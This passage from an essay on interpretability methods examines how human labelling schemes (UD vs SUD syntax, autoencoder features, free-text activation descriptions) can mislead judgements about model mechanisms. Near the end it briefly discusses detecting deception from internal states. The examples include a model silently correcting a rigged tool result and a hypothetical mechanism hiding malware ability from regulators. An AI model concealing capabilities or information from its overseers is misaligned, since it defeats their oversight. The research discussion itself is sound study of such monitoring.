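| Removing the information makes "has" more likely across a set of sentences | It affects the choice of verb in sentences like these | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works elsewhere |
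| In one particular sentence, removing it would have changed the verb | It mattered in that sentence | Other sentences |

Even the right kind of evidence usually leaves several explanations that the experiment can't tell apart. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them or weighing them reveals no difference, but a magnet does. This is close to Chomsky's reply, since a new kind of experiment can separate theories that fit all the earlier evidence. But such an experiment may not exist for every pair of theories.

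### Many explanations for one network

Researchers can count how many explanations fit a very small network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1, but not both. Another is to check whether either "the first but not the second" or "the second but not the first" is true.

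They searched for explanations in two ways, following common practice in interpretability:

- They looked for parts of the network that compute XOR correctly on their own, and found 85. On average, each part had about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logical steps.
- They took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where swapping internal states had exactly the effect each algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

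Some of these explanations differ only in where they locate the same algorithm, but many involve different steps. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, which is some reason to hope that models trained on many tasks are less ambiguous. Méloux and colleagues accept that toy networks may be a poor guide to language models, but argue that anyone who expects this ambiguity to disappear in larger models should show why.

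Some researchers also question whether an explanation has to be unique. If the goal is only to predict or control a model, several explanations may serve equally well. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. UD and SUD might be a similar case. However, a researcher who claims that a model uses UD rather than SUD can't treat the two as equally good explanations.

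Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a related problem in tests that swap internal states. Information about one step of an algorithm may be spread over many numbers in a hidden state, so researchers first learn a reversible map that gathers it in one place. The test then works like this:

1. Apply the map to the hidden states of two inputs.
2. Replace the part assigned to one step of the algorithm with the same part from the other input.
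3. Reverse the map and let the model finish.
4. Check whether the output is the one the algorithm would give after the same swap.

Researchers usually allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues proved that without this limit, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions, including that different inputs never produce identical hidden states. The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that researchers could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs.

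In practice, flexible maps did work on new inputs. The researchers used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Their algorithm first determines the order of the names and then chooses one. With a flexible map, Pythia models with random weights matched this algorithm in 100% of tests, although they had learned nothing about English. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

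Linear maps at least distinguish a trained model from a random one, which is a good reason to prefer them. But using only linear maps assumes that models store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that models sometimes don't. They see no principled way to decide how flexible the maps should be, the same problem researchers faced earlier with powerful probes.

A flexible map could contain the rules for converting between UD and SUD, so a match with one scheme would be little evidence against the other. A linear map might favour one of them. Before running the test, though, researchers would have to turn each scheme into an algorithm, with a definite step that finds the subject of "fallen" or of "have". The annotation manuals don't contain those steps, so researchers would have to invent them, and a poor match could result from the invented steps rather than the scheme.

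## What follows for checking mechanistic explanations against human-made labels?

A good match with human-made labels does not show that a model uses the categories behind them, and a poor match may result from problems with the labels. This applies to sparse autoencoder features as well as syntax trees, since researchers often interpret a feature by comparing the words it fires on with labels written by people or other models.

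### Labels, behaviour and planted mechanisms

Human labels are only one standard for checking an explanation. Researchers can also test whether the explanation predicts what the model does, or try their method on an artificial network in which they planted a known mechanism.

| Standard | What agreement shows | What disagreement shows |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | The model contains information that matches this labelling scheme | The component is meaningless, or the scheme divides sentences differently from the model |
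| Effects on behaviour | The component affects the output as predicted, at least on the inputs tested | The explanation is wrong, or the intervention was too crude, or another component took over |
| Planted mechanism | The method can find mechanisms of this kind | The method probably fails even where researchers know the answer |

Tracr, which DeepMind researchers published in 2023, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so its users know every step the network takes. InterpBench, from 2024, is a collection of small transformers trained to follow known steps, which makes their weights more like those of ordinary models. A method that fails to recover the known steps has usually made a mistake, although it could also have found another explanation that works equally well. Méloux and colleagues found many such explanations in their tiny XOR networks. Success is weaker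 evidence than failure, because a method that works on these transformers may not work on a large language model, which may contain nothing as tidy as a compiled program.

Planted mechanisms could help with the dispute over UD and SUD. Researchers could build one network that places words at UD distances and another that places them at SUD distances, then train both kinds of structural probe on both networks. If the UD probe scored higher even on the SUD network, the method would be biased towards UD's shallower trees, and we could learn little about BERT from UD's higher scores on it. Nobody appears to have built such a pair.

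### Scoring a feature against a label

To score a feature, a researcher runs labelled sentences through the model, records how strongly the feature fires on each word, and chooses a threshold above which the feature counts as active. The usual measures are then:

```
precision  =  active words with the label  /  all active words

recall     =  active words with the label  /  all words with the label
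```

Suppose a feature fires on the finite verb of 100 one-clause sentences and on no other word. The finite verb is an auxiliary in 60 of the sentences, as in "She has slept", and the only verb in the other 40, as in "She slept". A researcher wants to know whether the feature detects the root of the sentence.

The feature, the model and the sentences are the same under SUD and UD, but the scores differ. In SUD, the finite verb is the root of all 100 sentences, so precision and recall are both 100%. In UD, the root is "slept" in both examples, so the feature finds the root in 40 sentences and fires on the wrong word in the other 60. Precision and recall are then both 40%.

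How bad the UD result looks depends on the measure. If every sentence has six words, the scores are:

| Measure | SUD | UD |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 100% | 40% |
| Recall | 100% | 40% |
| Words classified correctly | 100% | 80% |
| Chance that the feature is stronger on a root than on another word (ties count half) | 100% | 64% |

The 80% is worse than it sounds, since a feature that never fired would classify 83% of the words correctly.

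A researcher who uses UD could recover the perfect score with the longer label "the root if it is finite, and otherwise its finite auxiliary". But people who search thousands of features for the best match to each UD relation are unlikely to try such a label. They might instead call the feature an auxiliary detector, with 100% recall and 60% precision, and treat its activity on "slept" in "She slept" as noise. So the scheme can influence which features researchers notice and what they call them.

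The perfect score under SUD doesn't prove that the feature detects roots, either, because the roots and the finite verbs in these sentences are the same words. In "She said that he left", "left" is finite but is not the root in either scheme, so only a finite-verb feature should fire on it.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with a neuron in an imaginary translation model. In the training data, every doctor is male and every male person is a doctor. A neuron that leads the model to choose the masculine Spanish article "el" therefore fits the labels "doctor" and "male" equally well. If the neuron responds to doctors, the model is guessing gender from profession, a bias it doesn't show if the neuron responds to a gender stated in the sentence. The researcher can find out which label is right only by testing sentences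 in which only one of the two properties is present.

Researchers can also start with a feature and write a description of it. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys this work. Usually, a language model is given the passages on which a neuron or feature fires most strongly and generates a description, such as "legal clauses". A second model uses the description to predict how strongly the feature will fire on each token of a new text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. In the study that introduced the method, only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL scored 0.8 or more.

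This score partly depends on how the second model understands the description. If the invented feature is described as "main verb", a model that follows school grammar will wrongly predict activity on "slept" in "She has slept". If the feature is described as "finite verb", the model should predict activity on "has". Feldhus and Kopf note more generally that a high score may reflect the predicting model's skill at matching patterns rather than a good description.

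Other measures in their survey test the description against the model's output. Researchers might strengthen a feature described as "legal clauses" and check whether the model writes more legal language. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, described a stricter test, in which researchers put the feature strengths predicted from descriptions back into the original model. If the descriptions captured everything important, the model should behave almost exactly as before. But the autoencoder loses some information even with its real feature strengths.

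### A benchmark that starts from a list of concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) shows how much of a modern evaluation can rest on labels chosen in advance. It tests methods for detecting and controlling concepts in two sizes of Gemma 2, a family of Google models from 2024. The concepts come from lists of descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, with 500 concepts for each of four layers.

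For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples by answering ordinary instructions and working the concept into its answers. The Gemma model wrote the negative examples by answering other instructions, without any mention of the concept. Each training set had 144 examples. A detector scores every token in a text, and the highest token score becomes the text's score.

One of the simplest detectors did best. It subtracts the average hidden state of the negative examples from that of the positive ones, and scores a new hidden state by how far it points in the resulting direction:

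```
w      =  average of positive hidden states − average of negative hidden states

score  =  h · w
```

Autoencoder features were not competitive, even though the list of concepts came from descriptions of those features. But a feature could fail this comparison either because it represents nothing coherent or because its description is wrong about what it represents. GPT-4o mini wrote its examples from the descriptions, so a feature with a bad description will fail even if it behaves consistently.

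The simple detector may also have had an unfair advantage, because different models wrote the positive and negative examples. It could learn to recognise GPT-4o mini's style as well as the concept. To limit this, the benchmark's test set includes harder negative examples in which GPT-4o mini uses a related word in a different sense. A detector that recognised only style would wrongly label these as positive.

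To measure control, Wu and colleagues strengthened a concept inside the model and had a language model grade the resulting text. It gave 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a 0 on any of them makes the final score 0. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any change to the model's internal state.

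That result is a reason not to use control as the only standard. A prompt controls a model very well without explaining anything about its mechanism. A feature's label should therefore help people predict which internal changes will have which effects, as well as help them steer the model.

### Words and the roles they fill

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, August 2026) scores features against combinations of a word and a grammatical role. The paper starts from the problem that a hidden state has to represent who did what as well as which words occurred. If a model only added together vectors for "actor", "see" and "chef", the result would be the same for "The actor will see the chef" and "The chef will see the actor".

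They propose that models combine each word, called a filler, with a vector for its role before adding:

```
h  ≈  W · (actor ⊗ subject  +  see ⊗ verb  +  chef ⊗ object)  +  b
```

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, so a filler with 128 numbers and a role with 4 give a product with 512. W and b turn the sum into a vector the same size as the hidden state. The word "actor" now contributes something different as a subject than as an object, but both contributions use the same word vector.

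Zhang and McCoy fitted this formula to sentences of the form "the [occupation] will [verb] the [occupation]", with 77 occupations and 5 verbs. They used three language models from 2024 and 2025 and three embedding models, which turn a whole sentence into one vector. For the language models, they used the hidden state at the full stop. The formula explained more than 60% of the variation in the language models' vectors and more than 90% in the embedding models' vectors.

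They then used the 159 possible combinations, such as "actor as subject", as the correct labels for autoencoder features. Their measure is the last one in the table for the finite-verb feature: the chance that a feature is stronger when the label applies than when it does not. A feature unrelated to its label would score about 50%. They tested an ordinary autoencoder, one that they trained to match the labels, and one that they calculated directly from the formula:

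| Model | Ordinary | Trained on the labels | Calculated from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT (embedding model) | 72.5% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.1% | 99.8% | 94.9% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 94.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97.9% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

For ModernBERT, the ordinary autoencoder has by far the lowest score, but it reconstructs the original vectors best (98% of the variation, against 97% and 93% for the others). Its features therefore summarize the vectors well without following the researchers' labels. Zhang and McCoy expected it to score lower because it was trained without the labels.

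The high scores are good evidence that these vectors contain which word fills which slot. They don't show that the slots are grammatical roles, because Zhang and McCoy assigned the roles by hand and every sentence has the same shape. The subject is always the second word, and it is always the one who does the seeing. If we renamed "subject" as "second word" or "agent", every number in the table would stay the same. Other sentences would separate the three descriptions:

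| Sentence | Position of "actor" | Grammatical role | Semantic role |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actor will see the chef | Second word | Subject | Agent |
| Tomorrow the actor will see the chef | Third word | Subject | Agent |
| The chef will be seen by the actor | Last word | Part of the phrase with "by" | Agent |

UD and SUD also fit the results equally well. In both, "actor" is a subject. They differ only in whether it depends on "see" or "will", and the three hand-made roles do not include that difference.

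Zhang and McCoy tested whether the structure affects behaviour. In one prompt, "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", the right continuation is "linguist". Researchers can normally change the answer to "actor" by copying a hidden state from a prompt about an actor. Zhang and McCoy instead used their formula to calculate the difference between the two hidden states, and got almost the same effects across layers and words (a correlation of at least 0.999 in all three language models). So the formula captures a difference that the model uses. But "linguist" is the agent in both sentences of the prompt and the subject of only the first, so the label "agent" would explain the result at least as well as "subject".

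An experiment can better distinguish between labels by fitting several role schemes to the same vectors. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues did this with recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time. Their schemes included positions counted from the left or from the right, positions in a tree, and a bag of words with no roles. A structured scheme fit some networks that had learned to copy digit sequences very closely. But for four models of natural sentences, the bag of words fit nearly as well as any more elaborate scheme. Without that comparison, researchers could have mistaken a fairly good fit to tree positions for evidence that the models represented sentences as trees.

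Soulos and colleagues went further in 2020 by letting the method learn the roles from the network's vectors. This removes the need to choose a scheme in advance, though people still have to work out what the learned roles mean. When the researchers changed the vectors according to the learned roles, the output changed as they had predicted. Zhang and McCoy note that roles could be learned in their setting too. Applying both approaches to Zhang and McCoy's recent models, with more varied sentences, would test grammatical roles much better than the fixed template does.

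### What if people have no word for it?

All of these tests assume that someone has already thought of the right label. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim questioned this assumption in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), arguing that models and people probably divide up the world differently, so people need new words for machine concepts they want to understand and human concepts they want to teach to machines. A useful new word should be general enough to reuse and specific enough to convey something precise. As a demonstration, they taught a model new words that controlled the length and variety of its answers.

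Results on grammar give the argument some support. Pythia-70M used one plural feature only when other words came between the subject and the verb, and neither UD nor SUD has a relation for such subjects. But a linguist can describe the feature in one ordinary sentence, so a missing label in a scheme is much weaker evidence than a missing human concept. Stronger evidence would be a feature that reliably affects the model's output but that people cannot describe accurately after a thorough search.

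Some researchers avoid the mismatch by training a model to use human labels from the start. For *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and labelled over a trillion tokens of training text. Their model, Steerling-8B, makes its predictions through a layer that gives each concept its own direction and has a separate part for information that no concept covers. Users can therefore calculate each concept's exact effect on the next token, and strengthen or weaken the concept directly. On average, the model's benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

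This settles whether the model uses the directions that carry the labels, but not whether the labels are the best ones. If Madsen and colleagues had included either UD's or SUD's "root" among the concepts, the model would presumably have learned a direction for it. Any concept that people had failed to name would end up in the part of the model without labels.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. For example, researchers may find one broad feature or several narrower ones in its place, depending on the settings of a sparse autoencoder. Many treat this as a defect because they assume only one of the results can be right. Williams and colleagues compare it to biology, where scientists study ecosystems, organs and molecules without asking which level is the real one. They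 would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

Large laboratories have moved in a similar direction for practical reasons. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring its progress on them.

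On this view, UD and SUD can both be good descriptions of one model. UD might give shorter instructions for finding who did what, and SUD for finding the verb that has to agree with the subject. That seems right to us, but some labels still describe the model better than others. "Finite verb" and "root" predict different activity in "She said that he left", and at most one prediction is correct. Williams and colleagues' standard is also only as strict as the tests used to apply it, because a label can be useful on one kind of text and fail on another. Lee and colleagues cite a feature for refusing requests that researchers found in chat-formatted text and that did not carry over to ordinary web text.

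### Do free-text descriptions escape the problem?

A newer approach does without a list of labels and has a language model describe a hidden state in its own words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. One turns a hidden state into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the hidden state from that text alone. The better the reconstruction, the higher the reward for the text:

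```
hidden state  →  text  →  reconstructed hidden state
```

This objective does not require the text to be true, or even readable. When the researchers started from plain copies of the model, the first copy wrote nonsense, so they first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each hidden state. After this, the reconstructions captured 30–40% of the variation in the hidden states, and further training raised this to 60–80%.

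Human vocabulary enters through those summaries. Their style, short paragraphs with bold headings, survived all the later training, and their grammatical terms may well survive too. If the summaries called "slept" the main verb of "She has slept", little in the later training would favor replacing that with a description in SUD's terms. Researchers could test this by training one system on summaries in UD's terms and another on summaries in SUD's, then comparing the final descriptions. If both systems reconstructed the hidden states equally well but kept their different terms, the terms would come from the summaries.

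Existing results give some reason to expect that outcome. In an experiment on a small Qwen model, a system that started from deliberately false summaries learned to reconstruct hidden states almost as well as one that started from sensible summaries, but nearly everything it wrote was still false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that their reconstructions improved during training while the rate of false statements about the input stayed roughly flat. For a text about Korean historical records, for instance, one description named a specific source that the text did not mention. Statements about the general theme were more reliable than statements about details, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring words were also more reliable.

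The descriptions are connected to the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 normally completed a rhyme about a carrot with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description of the hidden state at the end of the first line, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They turned both versions back into hidden states and added the difference to the model. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house", though the intervention worked only about half the time.

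A second test is more convincing because the edited words did not appear in the output. The researchers used a system prompt to offer the model a reward for even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often than after a random change of the same kind.

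Agreement with other labels is weaker support for an explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features generally supported the descriptions, but people or language models also have to put those features into words, so the two methods can agree because they share a vocabulary. The researchers add that the comparison is imprecise because the descriptions tend to be more specific than the features.

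Anthropic has used these descriptions to audit its models before release. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to break models down completely into understandable components to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The shift was partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to monitor their internal states directly, and partly because investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. For such uses, a rough description can be valuable if it leads an investigator to the right evidence, even if some details are wrong. In one case, descriptions that kept mentioning Russian led Anthropic's researchers to training data in which someone had translated the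 prompts into English but not the answers.

Free text is riskier when people disagree about what the words mean. Williams and colleagues discuss deception, which philosophers usually define as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief. By that definition, a model can deceive only if it has something like intentions, and it is controversial whether current models do. A looser definition would count any persistently misleading output as deception, but researchers could then detect it without looking inside the model.

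Fraser-Taliente and colleagues encountered the problem in a test where a rigged tool returned 492 as the answer to a sum. Claude Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. Descriptions of its hidden states referred to deception, but only at the point where it gave the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. Counting every mention of "deception" in those descriptions as a detection would have led to a different conclusion.

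Even when people agree on a definition, it may cover mechanisms that call for different responses. Williams and colleagues imagine three mechanisms that all conceal information. One hides from regulators that a model can write malware, one withholds the home addresses of public figures, and one withholds a diagnosis from a user with chest pain and sends them to emergency care. A detector could accurately find all three without giving a developer any basis for deciding which to remove.

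### A protocol for comparing schemes

The steps below are for comparing UD and SUD on a current model. They would also work for sparse autoencoder features or semantic roles, with small changes.

1. State the linking hypothesis before looking at the results. For example: "If the model follows SUD, a linear transformation will place 'She' closer to 'has' than to 'slept'. If it follows UD, the order will be reversed." The researchers should also say what result would count against both schemes.

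2. Use identical sentences, divided into the same words, with at least two sets of gold trees. Automatic conversion is good enough for most of the data, but because it copies annotation errors, a second group of annotators should label a few hundred sentences directly in SUD without seeing the UD trees.

3. Control for tree height and the number of labels. One check uses only sentences whose trees have the same height in both schemes, such as "She has slept". Another adds an artificial scheme that no linguist would defend. The researchers could reverse arbitrary UD links, for instance by making adverbs the heads of verbs, until the average height matches SUD's. If the probe does as well on this scheme as on SUD, SUD's treatment of function words has earned no credit. For labels, they can report unlabelled scores and then merge relations until both schemes have the same number.

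4. Train the same probes on an untrained copy of the network, and report the results for both. Suppose the scores were:

| | UD | SUD |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 80 | 76 |
| Same network with random weights | 60 | 52 |
| Gain from training | 20 | 24 |

UD's raw score is four points higher than SUD's, but SUD's gain is four points larger. Both figures belong in the paper, because a high starting score makes further gains harder.

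5. Report separately the links on which the schemes agree, such as the one between "the" and "garden". As with the determiners in the 2020 comparison on BERT, a gap there points to the shape of the tree. A measure that tolerates disputed heads is useful here as an addition to the ordinary score.

6. Test the explanation on behaviour that played no part in developing it. Suppose the researchers decide that the invented feature marks the finite verb, and that the model uses it to avoid adding a second one. Switching it off after "The keys have" should then make "fell" more likely relative to "fallen". They should develop the hypothesis on statements like this and test it on questions and embedded clauses, with random features of similar strength as a control. A competing label deserves the same chance to make a prediction, and if the predictions do equally well, the result is a tie.
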